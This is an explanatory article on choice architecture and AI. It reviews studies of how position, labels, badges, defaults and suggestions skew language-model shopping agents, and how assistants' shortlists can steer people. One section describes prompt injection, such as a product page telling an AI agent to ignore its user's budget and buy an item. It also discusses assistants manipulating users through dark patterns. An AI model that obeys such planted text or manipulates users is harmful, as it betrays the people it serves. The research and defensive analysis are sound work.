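# Choice Architecture and AI: How Options Steer Models, and How Models Steer People

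## What choice architecture is, and how it applies to AI models

Choice architecture is how options are presented to whoever must choose among them: their order, number, and wording, and which one takes effect if the chooser does nothing. The term comes from behavioral economics, where for a long time the chooser was always a person. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, now choose among options that others have laid out and also present options to people.

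Choice architecture can influence an AI model when the model is the one choosing. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents, which are language models that take actions such as browsing or buying for a user. They showed each agent two product pages in a simulated online store and asked it to put the better product in the cart. In some runs, they added a line under one product's title, such as "This product is a best seller!" Such lines made most of the 17 models more likely to buy that product, though the user had expressed no preference for popular products.

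Models can also steer people. Suppose someone asks an assistant for a laptop under $900. The assistant looks through forty and replies with three, the top one labeled "best for most people", and the person buys that one. It may well be the right laptop, but the assistant excluded thirty-seven others before the person saw anything, and it also chose the order, the label and the descriptions of the remaining three. Those three are the option set, which means the options the chooser sees rather than all that exist.

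The laptop buyer is getting assistance, in which the AI proposes options and the person picks one. The user of the shopping agent has delegated the choice itself to the AI. Cherep and colleagues point out that because people who delegate don't spell out which site to use or which signals to trust, they assume the decision won't depend on superficial cues or arbitrary ordering. Many real tasks mix assistance and delegation. For example, an agent that browses a store full of badges and then writes a shortlist can present a seller's badge to the buyer as if it were its own judgment.

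### Nudges, defaults, frames and decoys

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term "choice architecture", meaning the way options are presented, in their book *Nudge* (2008). The choice architect is whoever designs that presentation, and can be a website, a seller, a tool maker or an AI model. The book defines a nudge as choice architecture that changes behavior predictably "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives" (quoted in DellaVigna and Linos, 2020, *RCTs to Scale*). Putting healthy food at eye level is a nudge (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026, *Mecha-nudges for Machines*), but banning or taxing unhealthy food is not.

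The clause about incentives matters for interpreting experiments on AI. One of the lines Cherep and colleagues inserted was "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", which changes how much the buyer gets for the money. An agent that responds to it may just be choosing the better deal.

A default is the option that takes effect unless the chooser changes it. In the classic study, *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) looked at enrollment in 401(k) plans, the standard workplace pension in the United States. New employees originally had to sign up, but under a later rule they were enrolled automatically unless they opted out. Participation among new hires rose from 49% to 86%, even though everyone had the same choices. Many of the automatically enrolled also kept the default contribution rate and investment fund, a combination few earlier employees had picked. Madrian and Shea put this down partly to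 inertia and partly to employees taking the default for investment advice. Following a default for the second reason can be sensible if defaults usually reflect somebody's considered judgment.

Framing means stating the same facts in different words. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programs. One group of 152 read that program A would save 200 people for certain, while program B had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of them, 72% chose the sure option. Another group of 155 read about the same programs described by deaths instead. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22%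 of this group chose the sure option.

Their explanation, prospect theory, is that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which the wording sets, and that each additional unit of gain or loss matters a little less than the one before. Saving 600 people therefore feels less than three times as good as saving 200, so people prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving 600. Similarly, 600 deaths feel less than one and a half times as bad as 400, so they prefer a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths to 400 for certain. (The full theory also replaces each probability with a decision weight, which tends to favor the same choices.)

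Splitting a decision in two can have a similar effect. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better on both counts. When 86 other people saw these two combinations already added up, all of them chose the better one.

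A decoy is an option that someone adds to change the choice between the others, without expecting anyone to take it. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto described the standard kind in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1982). Suppose one printer costs $100 and has four stars, and another costs $200 and has five. Add a third at $130 with four stars. It is worse than the $100 printer, but it is still cheaper than the $200 one. Huber, Payne and Puto found that adding such an option can raise the share of people who choose the one that beats it, here the $100 printer. In many standard models of choice this can't happen, because a new option can only take customers away from the existing ones.

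A cue is a badge, endorsement or sentence attached to one option, such as the best-seller line. A position effect is a change in an option's chance of being chosen caused only by its place in the list. Experimenters measure the effects of cues and position using the choice rate, the share of trials in which the chooser picks a given option. They report differences in percentage points, so a rise from 40% to 50% is 10 points. They can also express a cue's effect as a price difference. If an agent picks a badged product exactly half the time when it costs 12% more than an otherwise matched rival, the badge has a price-equivalent of 12%.

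### How far nudges move people

The effect of nudges on pension enrollment is not typical of nudges in general. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average of d = 0.43, meaning that nudged and un-nudged groups differed by 43% of a standard deviation. An effect that large would make nudging useful almost anywhere, but publication bias makes the average too high. Studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than studies that find none.

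Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalyzed the same data with statistical models that estimate how many results are missing. The average effect fell to 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. They found evidence against any average effect for nudges that supply information or help people follow through on a decision. The evidence was inconclusive for nudges that change the structure of the choice, such as defaults. Effects differed widely from study to study, so some nudges may work even where the average effect is zero.

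Researchers still disagree about how much to trust the near-zero average. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91% of the observed effects are positive. The correction models assume that true effects follow a bell curve, and a bell curve centered near zero has about as many negative effects as positive ones. Since hardly any negative effects appear in the data, the models imply that researchers left them unpublished. But a lopsided distribution, with most nudges doing little and a few doing a lot, would produce much the same data with far fewer unpublished failures, and the published results alone can't show which distribution is right. Using only the positive results and correcting for selection among them, Replication Index estimates an average effect of 0.37, with a range from 0.14 to 0.60. This estimate leaves out the nudges that backfired, so it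 isn't an average for all nudges.

One way to avoid publication bias is to examine every trial an organization ran, including the unpublished ones. DellaVigna and Linos did this with the complete records of two "nudge units", teams that apply behavioral science to government services in the United States. Across 126 randomized trials with more than 23 million people, the average nudge raised the desired behavior by 1.4 percentage points. In a comparison sample of 26 trials from academic journals, the average was 8.7 points, which fell to 3.2 after they corrected for selective publication. They estimated that an academic trial without a significant result had about a one-in-ten chance of being written up and published.

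This is the most reliable estimate available for light-touch nudges such as reminders, simplified letters and comparisons with neighbors. It doesn't cover changes to defaults, because DellaVigna and Linos excluded them from their main analysis. They note that default changes tend to have larger effects.

A much wider analysis by Tim Kaiser and colleagues, in RePEc's *New Economics Papers on Nudge and Boosting* (2025), pools 269 meta-analyses and 6,327 randomized trials. Its average effect falls from 0.173 to 0.063 standard deviations after correction. The analysis can't isolate nudging because it also includes financial incentives and "boosts", which train people to decide better. Still, it shows the familiar pattern of a small positive average with a lot of unexplained variation. A reworded letter probably moves people by a point or two, and a default by considerably more. Any claim that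 AI models are easier or harder to steer than people therefore depends on which of these effects is the comparison.

### How a model meets its options

AI models often receive options as text, rather than by glancing along a shelf as a shopper would. In the experiments by Cherep and colleagues, the agent received HTML, the code behind a web page, cut down to the elements then in view. It got no images and had to scroll to get the rest of the page. Other agents work from screenshots, which software converts into numbers that the model processes alongside words. Others receive structured data from a store's server, as a list of records with fields such as price, rating and delivery date.

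The format in which a model receives the options determines which parts of the choice architecture reach it. Stripped-down HTML omits most information about color and font size. Structured data leaves out the page design entirely, so the choice of which fields to include matters instead. Nearly every format preserves order, because a list has to put one option first.

From this input the model computes a score for each possible next piece of text and turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the answer is a single label, and option $i$ has the score $z_i$. Then

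$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$, the temperature, controls how random the output is. Two equally scored products each have a 50% chance. If a badge adds 1 to the score of one of them, its chance at $T = 1$ rises to 73%. At $T = 0.1$, the setting Cherep and colleagues used wherever a model allowed it, the same badge takes it above 99.9%. But if the badged product started 3 points behind, then at $T = 1$ the badge only lifts it from about 5% to 12%. So a small change in presentation has the most room to work when the options are otherwise close, and a low temperature can turn a slight lean into something that looks like a fixed rule.

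Real agents are more complicated than the formula. Many current models have a reasoning setting, which controls how much text the model generates before it answers. That text becomes part of the input for the decision, so a line calling a product a best seller can enter the input twice, once from the page and again from the model's reasoning about it.

### Nudges and prompt injection

A model receives its user's instructions and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, which makes it vulnerable to prompt injection, a form of influence with no close counterpart for human shoppers. In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that the model will read. For example, a product page might tell any AI agent to ignore its user's budget and buy the item. A nudge arranges or describes the options without changing the agent's task. Frey and Ethayarajh similarly distinguish the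 two, writing that prompt injection acts directly on the model, is hard to avoid, and often removes options, whereas a nudge works through the environment and keeps the options in place. They also distinguish nudges to AI agents from traditional search engine optimization, which tunes pages for search software but leaves the final decision to a human.

A framework from economics, Bayesian persuasion, makes the idea of a nudge more exact. The choice architect and the chooser begin with the same beliefs about something uncertain, such as a product's quality. The architect commits to a rule for which signals to show in which circumstances. The chooser sees a signal, updates those beliefs, and takes the action with the best expected result. The architect controls only the signals, while the available actions and their payoffs stay the same. A successful prompt injection doesn't fit this framework,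 because it changes what the chooser is trying to do. The framework also can't account for the disease problem unless the chooser's reasoning is limited in some way, because two wordings of the same facts would leave a perfect reasoner with the same beliefs. Frey and Ethayarajh do limit the chooser to what a particular class of models can extract from a text, but they do so because spelling out the architect's rule and computing the exact updates becomes intractable when the signals are free-form text.

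Some lines are hard to classify as either nudges or injected instructions. One cue that Cherep and colleagues used reads "This product is available only for the next hour—Buy now!" It contains a command, but it is ordinary sales talk that any human visitor might see, and they count it as a nudge. A workable test is whether the sentence is about the product or about the agent's job. A filter that removes commands aimed at AI systems will catch the injected line about the budget but leave "best seller", which may even be true.

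### When steering counts as manipulation

The definition of a nudge doesn't require it to benefit the person choosing. Automatic pension enrollment and a pre-ticked box for travel insurance both work because people tend to keep the default. A design that steers users against their own interests for the provider's benefit, whether in an interface or a conversation, is usually called a dark pattern.

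Scholars disagree about where steering becomes manipulation. Sunstein's *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016) calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. This makes manipulation a matter of degree, and the judgment depends heavily on what counts as sufficient. *Online Manipulation* (2019), by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, defines manipulation as covert influence that exploits weaknesses in someone's decision-making. It distinguishes manipulation from persuasion, which openly appeals to reasons, and from coercion, which openly removes acceptable alternatives. A pre-ticked box with a large notice beside it hides nothing, so it would not be manipulative under the second definition, but it may be under Sunstein's if it works mainly on people who never stop to think.

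The law sets a higher bar. The European Union's AI Act (2024) prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behavior, where this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. A shortlist that steers someone toward a laptop costing $20 more would probably not meet that standard. The Act does cover distortion that is the effect of a technique as well as its objective, which helps when a model favors certain products because of an accident of its training. Such a model may have no aim in any ordinary sense, so an account of manipulation that requires a purpose would have to find it in the company that built or deployed the model, if anywhere.

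Less of this applies when the model is the one being steered. Sunstein, like Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, is concerned with people's authority over their own decisions. A shopping agent may have no interests of its own, in which case a seller who sways it with a badge does not wrong it. We can still ask whether the cue displaced the comparison the user had asked for, and whether anyone could see that happening. The user usually can't, because only the agent read the page with the badge. The closest human case is a supplier who takes a company's purchasing officer out to an expensive lunch, and the company ends up paying too much for its paper.

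## Order and labels: how an option's place changes a model's choice

Order can affect a model's choice even when no option has a badge. In a small example from *Bits or permutations?*, Khan, L and Misri (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, which items would be most useful at home during a power failure. The options, labeled A to D, were flashlights and extra batteries, hats and sunscreen, raincoats and umbrellas, and insect spray and jackets. They asked four times, rotating the options so that each one appeared beside each letter once. The model picked the flashlights every time. A copy they had compressed to save memory answered "A" every time, so it picked the flashlights only when they were option A.

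The compressed copy may have favored either the letter A or whichever option came first. A preference for "A" would do little harm in a store, where products usually have no letters, but a preference for the first option could affect almost any list.

### Telling a label from a place

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) showed in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* that order and labels had large effects on the models of the time. They took four-option exam questions and moved every correct answer to the same letter. LLaMA-30B scored 53% with the original order, 68% when the correct answer was always A, and 41% when it was always D. The pattern differed between models. GPT-3.5 Turbo did best when the correct answer was always C (74%) and worst when it was always D (61%).

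Moving the answers can't show whether a model prefers the letter or the place, because A normally comes first. So Zheng and colleagues ran two more tests. In one they shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C, and a preference for first place would no longer favor any one letter. In the other they removed the letters and had the model choose by the text of the options, so that only a preference for place could remain.

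Zheng and colleagues measured bias as the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the correct answer's possible labels, or across its possible places when there were no labels. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, this was 5.5 points with the usual letters, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with no letters. Removing the letters reduced the bias in most of the 20 models, and the researchers concluded that labels were a primary cause. Place also affected the models' choices, but irregularly. LLaMA-30B, for example, still had a pronounced bias without letters.

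Removing the letters also changes the task, though. With no letter for the open models to predict, the researchers had to score them by how probable each option's full text was, which usually lowered accuracy. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) repeated the shuffling test in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, but the results varied so much between models that they called it inconclusive. They also replaced the letters with rare symbols that have no natural order. The models still favored particular symbols, and shuffling those symbols changed the bias unpredictably. Labels clearly mattered in these models, but it remained unclear how much of the remaining bias came from an option's place.

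Much of this work took a model's answer to be whichever letter it rated most likely to come next. *Look at the Text* (2024) compared that method with reading what the model actually wrote, and concluded that models trained to follow instructions are more robust than the letter probabilities suggest. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) found that some models avoided D rather than favoring A.

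### How often answers change, and where they go

Reordering still changes the answers of many newer models. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 12 benchmarks. Each model answered every question once per rotation, as in the flashlight example. On benchmarks with at least three options, moving the correct answer from a model's worst letter to its best raised accuracy by an average of 16.7 percentage points. About 15% of model pairs swapped ranks on a benchmark depending on the rotation.

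A model that ignored order would give each of four letters a quarter of its answers. Ok and colleagues show that any departure from this is the product of two things:

$$\text{SD}(\text{all answers}) = \text{flip rate} \times \text{SD}(\text{answers to flipping questions})$$

SD is the standard deviation of the letters' shares. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model picks a different option in at least one rotation. If the model picks the same option in every rotation, that option appears once under each letter, so the question adds equally to all four letters' totals. Therefore, only questions that flip can make the totals uneven.

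Suppose reordering the options changes one model's answer on 10% of questions, and it always picks A on those. Reordering changes a second model's answer on half of the questions, where it picks A 40% of the time and B, C and D 20% each. If their remaining answers are spread evenly over the four letters, both models pick A 32.5% of the time overall and each other letter 22.5%. Counting letters alone would make the models look equally biased, though order affects the second model on five times as many questions.

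The flip rate fell steeply as accuracy rose (rank correlation −0.95). Flips were also concentrated on questions where the model's top two options had similar probabilities. But the rotations always keep A in first place, so this method can't separate a preference for a letter from a preference for a place.

The problem extends to models that read images. Zhang (2026), in *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions*, tested seven of them, reading a single label from each without letting it reason. Reversing the list of options changed between 3.5% and 36% of answers on most datasets, and 30% to 45% on MMMU, whose questions often involve several images. Zhang also points out that if every image classification question lists the same classes in the same order, with "annual crop" always first, a preference for the first option looks the same as a preference for annual crops. A photographed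 shelf of numbered products has a similar flaw, since the numbers normally follow the layout. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) varies the numbers and the layout separately.

### Eight products in a simulated shop

The most detailed evidence on how position affects choice when options have no letter labels comes from shopping. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock store that showed eight products in two rows of four. An AI agent received a screenshot and a request to choose something that would suit a typical person, then put one product in the cart. The store covered eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, each with eight listings taken from Amazon. The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all without extended reasoning.

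All three agents always stayed within a stated budget and found a requested brand. But when eight listings were identical except that one was 1% cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheaper one 9% of the time. When the only difference was that one listing had a rating 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 29% of the time. Sometimes the agent hadn't noticed the difference. Other times it had, but dismissed the lower price as a probable display error or said it preferred the "standard" price.

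To measure the effect of position, Allouah and colleagues generated 500 versions of the page for each category. In each, they shuffled the products, randomly changed their prices, ratings and review counts, and randomly assigned "Sponsored" tags, "Overall Pick" tags and scarcity notices such as "Only 3 Remaining". Because the products were shuffled, those in the top row were no better on average than those below, so any advantage of the top row had to come from its position.

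They analyzed the purchases with a conditional logit model, a standard tool in economics for choices from a set. It gives product $j$ on page $i$ a score:

$$V_{ij} = \beta_{\text{place}} \cdot x_{ij} + \beta_{\text{tag}} \cdot t_{ij} + \beta_p \ln(\text{price}_{ij}) + \beta_r\,\text{rating}_{ij} + \beta_n \ln(\text{reviews}_{ij}) + \theta_j$$

Here $x_{ij}$ records the product's row and column, $t_{ij}$ records its tags, and $\theta_j$ is the appeal of the product itself, including its brand and picture. The $\beta$ coefficients say how much each feature adds to the score. The model also assumes a random influence on each product's appeal, with a particular bell-like distribution, which leads to this probability of purchase:

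$$P(j \text{ chosen on page } i) = \frac{e^{V_{ij}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8} e^{V_{ik}}}$$

This has the same form as the formula a language model uses to turn its internal scores into probabilities, but Allouah and colleagues inferred their scores from what the agents bought.

For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row adds 1.224 to a product's score, and being in the first, second or third column adds −0.297, 0.557 or 0.416, respectively. The bottom row and the fourth column are the baseline, so they add zero. If all eight products are identical, only place affects their shares of purchases. The second product in the top row then scores 1.224 + 0.557 = 1.781, and $e^{1.781}$ is about 5.94. The same calculation for all eight places gives a total of about 22.0, so this product gets 5.94/22.0, or 27% of purchases. The bottom-left product scores −0.297, and $e^{-0.297}$ is about 0.74, so it gets 3%.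 Equal treatment would give each product 12.5%.

The same calculation for all three models gives these shares of purchases for identical products:

| Place | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, column 1 | 11% | 37% | 13% |
| Top row, column 2 | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| Top row, column 3 | 23% | 12% | 20% |
| Top row, column 4 | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Bottom row, column 1 | 3% | 13% | 9% |
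| Bottom row, column 2 | 8% | 4% | 6% |
| Bottom row, column 3 | 7% | 4% | 14% |
| Bottom row, column 4 | 5% | 4% | 12% |

All three models favor the top row, but the effect of the column varies by model. The top-left corner is by far the best place with GPT-4.1, but it gets slightly less than an equal share with Claude Sonnet 4. A store therefore can't assume that the same position is best for every agent. These are fitted values from a formula that assumes the top row helps equally in every column, so the true share for any single place could differ somewhat.

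A product's position, like a badge, matters most when the products are otherwise similar. Moving from the bottom row to the top multiplies the odds that Claude Sonnet 4 picks a product by $e^{1.224}$, or 3.4, so a product with 1% of purchases would rise to only about 3%. Even so, when Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 is choosing, a seller whose product moved to the top row could roughly double the price without losing sales.

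All three agents favored lower prices, higher ratings and more reviews, and were roughly as sensitive to price as human shoppers. But they weighed these features differently, so they bought different things. When Allouah and colleagues shuffled only the products' positions, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit fitness watch 45% of the time, while the other two models each chose it about 25% of the time.

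### Tags, plain data and a model update

Tags also changed the models' choices. For a product that would otherwise get 10% of purchases, a "Sponsored" tag reduced its share to 8.9% with Claude Sonnet 4, 8.0% with GPT-4.1 and 7.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. An "Overall Pick" tag raised it to 24%, 20% and 43%, in the same order. The scarcity notice had little effect with Claude and GPT-4.1 and modestly reduced the product's share with Gemini.

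Advertising can still be worthwhile for sellers despite the penalty for the "Sponsored" tag, because an advertisement usually buys a better position too. Claude Sonnet 4's estimated odds of choosing a sponsored product in the top row are still about three times its odds of choosing the same product, untagged, in the row below.

Order and tags still affected choices when Allouah and colleagues gave the agents the same information as a plain data list instead of screenshots, with no images or page layout. With identical products, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the first in the list about 30% of the time and the last about 4%. GPT-4.1 also favored first place, but less strongly, while Gemini 2.5 Flash favored third. The "Overall Pick" tag had a larger effect than it did with screenshots, raising a 10% share to between 56% and 73%, depending on the model. The "Sponsored" tag cut a 10% share to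 1.8% with GPT-4.1 but had little effect on Gemini. Sending agents structured data instead of web pages therefore wouldn't by itself make them indifferent to order or tags.

These preferences are also unstable. During the study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The preview had slightly favored the bottom row, with a top-row coefficient of −0.071, while the official release favored the top, at 0.586. Moving a product up a row had slightly lowered its odds of being chosen, but after the update it multiplied them by 1.8. The update also changed which products sold best. One fitness watch's share fell by 25 points, though nothing about the product or store had changed. The top-row coefficient for Gemini 2.5 Flash later rose from 0.344 in August 2025 to 0.659 in late September, even though the model's name stayed the same. The coefficients for Claude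 Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 hardly changed over the same weeks.

### Why studies disagree about which place wins

Other shopping experiments seem to conflict over which position models favor. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found that its shopping agent disproportionately chose the first option, and almost always did so when it saw images. But Cherep and colleagues, who had agents compare two product pages in separate browser tabs, mostly found the reverse. When the products had the same rating and price, 12 of 17 models significantly favored the one they viewed second, by 14 to 51 points. GPT-4.1 Nano favored the one it viewed first by 93 points. GPT-5, o3 and the two Llama 4 models showed no clear effect.

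Part of the disagreement may come from what "first" means. In the experiment by Cherep and colleagues, the agent started on the right-hand tab and then moved to the left-hand one, so the product it viewed second was also first in the list of open tabs. A preference for the most recent page would therefore produce the same data as a preference for the first tab. The agent may also favor the second product because that page is already open when it finishes comparing, and buying the other product takes an extra step.

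Order effects also depend on how close the options are. When products differed in rating and price, only four of the 17 models showed a significant order effect. GPT-5, one of the four, favored the product it viewed first by 17 points, but this preference disappeared when the products were matched. A large order effect among matched products therefore does not reliably predict how a model will choose when one product is plainly better.

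Averages can completely hide a model's preference for a particular place in the order. Experimenters usually show each pair of products in both orders so that neither benefits from its place. But *A Cue's Hidden Price* points out that an agent that always picks the first product will then choose each one exactly half the time. It will look indifferent between them unless researchers check the two orders separately.

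Finally, the order in which offers arrive can sway a model even when their order in a list does not. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which customers' agents search for restaurants or contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, and pay for an offer. When a search returned three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often. Only the small model Qwen3-4B strongly preferred one, the third. But every model favored the first proposal it received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time. This preference was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, and even then it accepted the third proposal only 13% of the time.

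An agent sees search results all at once, but proposals arrive one by one. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the agents were settling for the first acceptable offer without comparing it to the rest. This does the customer no harm if all the offers are equally good, but an agent that pays before reading the others can't know whether they are. Accepting the first offer also rewards businesses more for replying quickly than for offering a good price.

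This habit may help explain why customers in the same market were worse off when searches returned more results. Going from three results to a hundred reduced customers' total benefit (the value of what they got minus what they paid) by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses, making a bad early proposal more likely.

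Position doesn't always have a large effect on a model's choice, even in a plain list. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), agents chose among songs listed in random order. Most of the models showed little position bias, and people showed more. But a small bias can have large consequences if earlier choices affect the list's order. When a chart puts the most recommended songs at the top, a slight preference for the top helps whichever song gets ahead early, and each new recommendation makes that song harder to displace.

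## Defaults, suggestions and highlighted information

Defaults and suggestions deliberately single out one option, whereas an option's place in a list may be accidental. To measure how strongly models respond to defaults and suggestions, *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) tested 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on a game that psychologists had already used with people. Each option in the game is worth a known number of points, so the researchers could tell whether following a nudge helped or hurt the player, which is rarely possible with products in a shop.

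### The basket game

The player sees a table with a column for each basket and a row for each type of prize. The table gives the value of each prize but hides how many of them each basket contains. The player can pay to reveal cells one at a time, usually for 2 points each, and then picks a basket. For basket $b$, the result is

$$\text{earnings} = \sum_k p_k\, n_{kb} - \text{reveal costs}$$

where $p_k$ is the value of prize $k$ and $n_{kb}$ is the number of those prizes in the basket. The prize values always add up to 30, and a cell holds from 0 to 10 prizes, with an average of five. A basket picked at random is therefore worth 30 × 5 = 150 points on average.

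Here is a small grid with everything revealed:

| | Basket 1 | Basket 2 | Basket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize A (23 points each) | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Prize B (7 points each) | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Total value | 155 | 182 | 143 |

A sensible player starts by revealing row A, because those prizes are worth the most. This deducts 6 points and shows that basket 2 has the most A prizes, so the player picks it and earns 182 − 6 = 176 points. Revealing row B as well would deduct another 6 points and lead to the same choice. Picking a basket without revealing anything earns 160 points on average in this grid.

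The models received the table as text and called functions to reveal cells and choose baskets. Cherep and colleagues compared them with people who had played matching games in the original experiment by Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths (2023). Some models searched badly even without a nudge. GPT-3.5 Turbo rarely revealed anything, while GPT-4o Mini often uncovered entire rows or columns. In games with no default, people averaged 161 points and GPT-4o Mini averaged 143, less than it would have earned by picking at random without spending points to reveal cells. Showing the models 12 games played by people made some of them search more normally, but did little to change how they responded to nudges.

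### The default basket

In half of the games in the default experiment, the player could accept or decline a default basket before revealing anything. The default was the basket with the most prizes, regardless of their value. In the grid above, that is basket 1, with 13. Accepting it earns 155 points, 21 fewer than revealing row A first. If every prize were worth 15 points, basket 1 would be worth 195 and be the best choice. The default is therefore a decent guess, but it gets less reliable as the prizes become more unequal in value.

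Unlike an employee with a default pension plan, the player has to respond to the offer. The instructions also call the basket "recommended" and truthfully explain how the game selects it, so a player who accepts may be following advice rather than avoiding effort.

When no default was offered, people picked the basket that would have been the default 51% of the time, and most models came close. With the default offered, people picked it 88% of the time. GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3 Mini picked it every time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5 Mini did so 99% of the time. Several stronger models, including GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not differ significantly from people.

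The models that always took the default earned more than people did. In an earlier version of the study, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), four of the eight models averaged exactly 179.5 points when they had a default, against 175 for people. Their scores match because they took the same baskets and spent no points on looking inside. The researchers worry that these models would have accepted a bad default just as readily. People accepted the default less often than most models did, but they were about as likely to accept it when it wasn't the best basket as when it was.

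With only the basic instructions, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every default at the start, yet in roughly nine games out of ten it went on to pick the same basket it had declined. A test that recorded only its answer to the offer would have made it look immune to defaults.

### Suggestions, early and late

A suggestion draws attention to a basket chosen at random. An early suggestion appears at the start of the game and reveals the basket's largest cell for free, with a line such as "Consider basket 5 - it has 6 B prizes!" A late suggestion appears after the player has provisionally picked one of five baskets. The game then adds a sixth basket, again with its largest cell revealed, and the player can switch to it.

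Because the suggested basket is random, it is no better on average than the rest. A player who ignored early suggestions would still pick the suggested basket about one time in six (17%). People took early suggestions 35% of the time in the 2026 analysis, and eight of the 14 models took them significantly more often. In the preprint, people took them 37% of the time, and the rates for its eight models ranged from 62% (Gemini 1.5 Flash) to 99% (Claude 3 Haiku).

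Many models accepted late suggestions 42% to 77% of the time, compared with 25% for people, but Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted them only 13% of the time and o3 Mini only 7%. GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted both kinds of suggestion about as often as people did.

The preprint gives a higher figure for people's acceptance of late suggestions, 34%. Both versions use data from the same human experiment, so the gap probably comes from a change in the statistical model. Timing hardly affected acceptance in the preprint's figures, but in the later figures people were 10 percentage points less likely to take a late suggestion than an early one. Some drop is reasonable, because a player who has already paid to find a good basket has less reason to switch to a random one. Cherep and colleagues treat large timing effects in models as a sign of trouble, since timing doesn't change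 what the suggested basket is worth.

A model that often trades its chosen basket for a worse one is harder to defend. In the preprint, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4o often did this, while o3 Mini and the Gemini and Claude models did so less often.

Suggestions left people's earnings almost unchanged, at 171 to 174 points. Most models earned between 137 and 166 points with suggestions. Several of these models had also done poorly without suggestions, so the suggestions explain only part of their low earnings.

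### Making some information cheaper

The third nudge highlights a row of the table instead of a basket. Revealing a cell in one randomly chosen row costs 1 point, while cells in the other rows cost 3. This is a borderline nudge because it changes a price, though only the price of information.

Suppose row B is on sale in the small grid. Revealing it costs 3 points and makes basket 1 look best, so the player earns 155 − 3 = 152. Revealing row A costs 9 points but leads the player to choose basket 2 and earn 173. A player who reveals row B because of the discount therefore earns 21 points less.

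Cherep and colleagues recorded where each player looked first. People started in the cheap row 94% of the time when it held the most valuable prize, but only 57% of the time when another prize was worth more. In the second case, eight models still started there 83% to 100% of the time. One of these was Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 86%, although it had responded to defaults and suggestions much as people did. GPT-5, o3 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet again resembled people.

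Starting with a less valuable row may be the better deal if its prize is worth nearly as much as the best one and looking there is a third of the price. But the eight models' rates were so high that they can't have been distinguishing much between good discounts and bad ones. Two older models had the opposite problem. When the cheap row was the best place to look, GPT-3.5 Turbo started there only 24% of the time, and Claude 3 Haiku 1% of the time.

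### Nudges designed to help

The fourth nudge reveals six cells for free at the start of the game, without recommending a choice. Three of them are always random. The other three are chosen in one of three ways: at random, by taking the cells with the most extreme values (those furthest from the average of five), or by using a mathematical model of human search. The model describes a player who reveals another cell only when doing so is worth more than it costs, and it is used to pick the cells that should raise that player's earnings the most. Since every game starts with six revealed cells, any difference in earnings between the three methods comes from the quality of the information.

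People earned 163 points with random cells, 170 with extreme ones and 175 with the selected ones. Many of the models improved in the same order:

| Player | Random cells | Extreme cells | Selected cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 163 | 170 | 175 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 157 | 162 | 176 |
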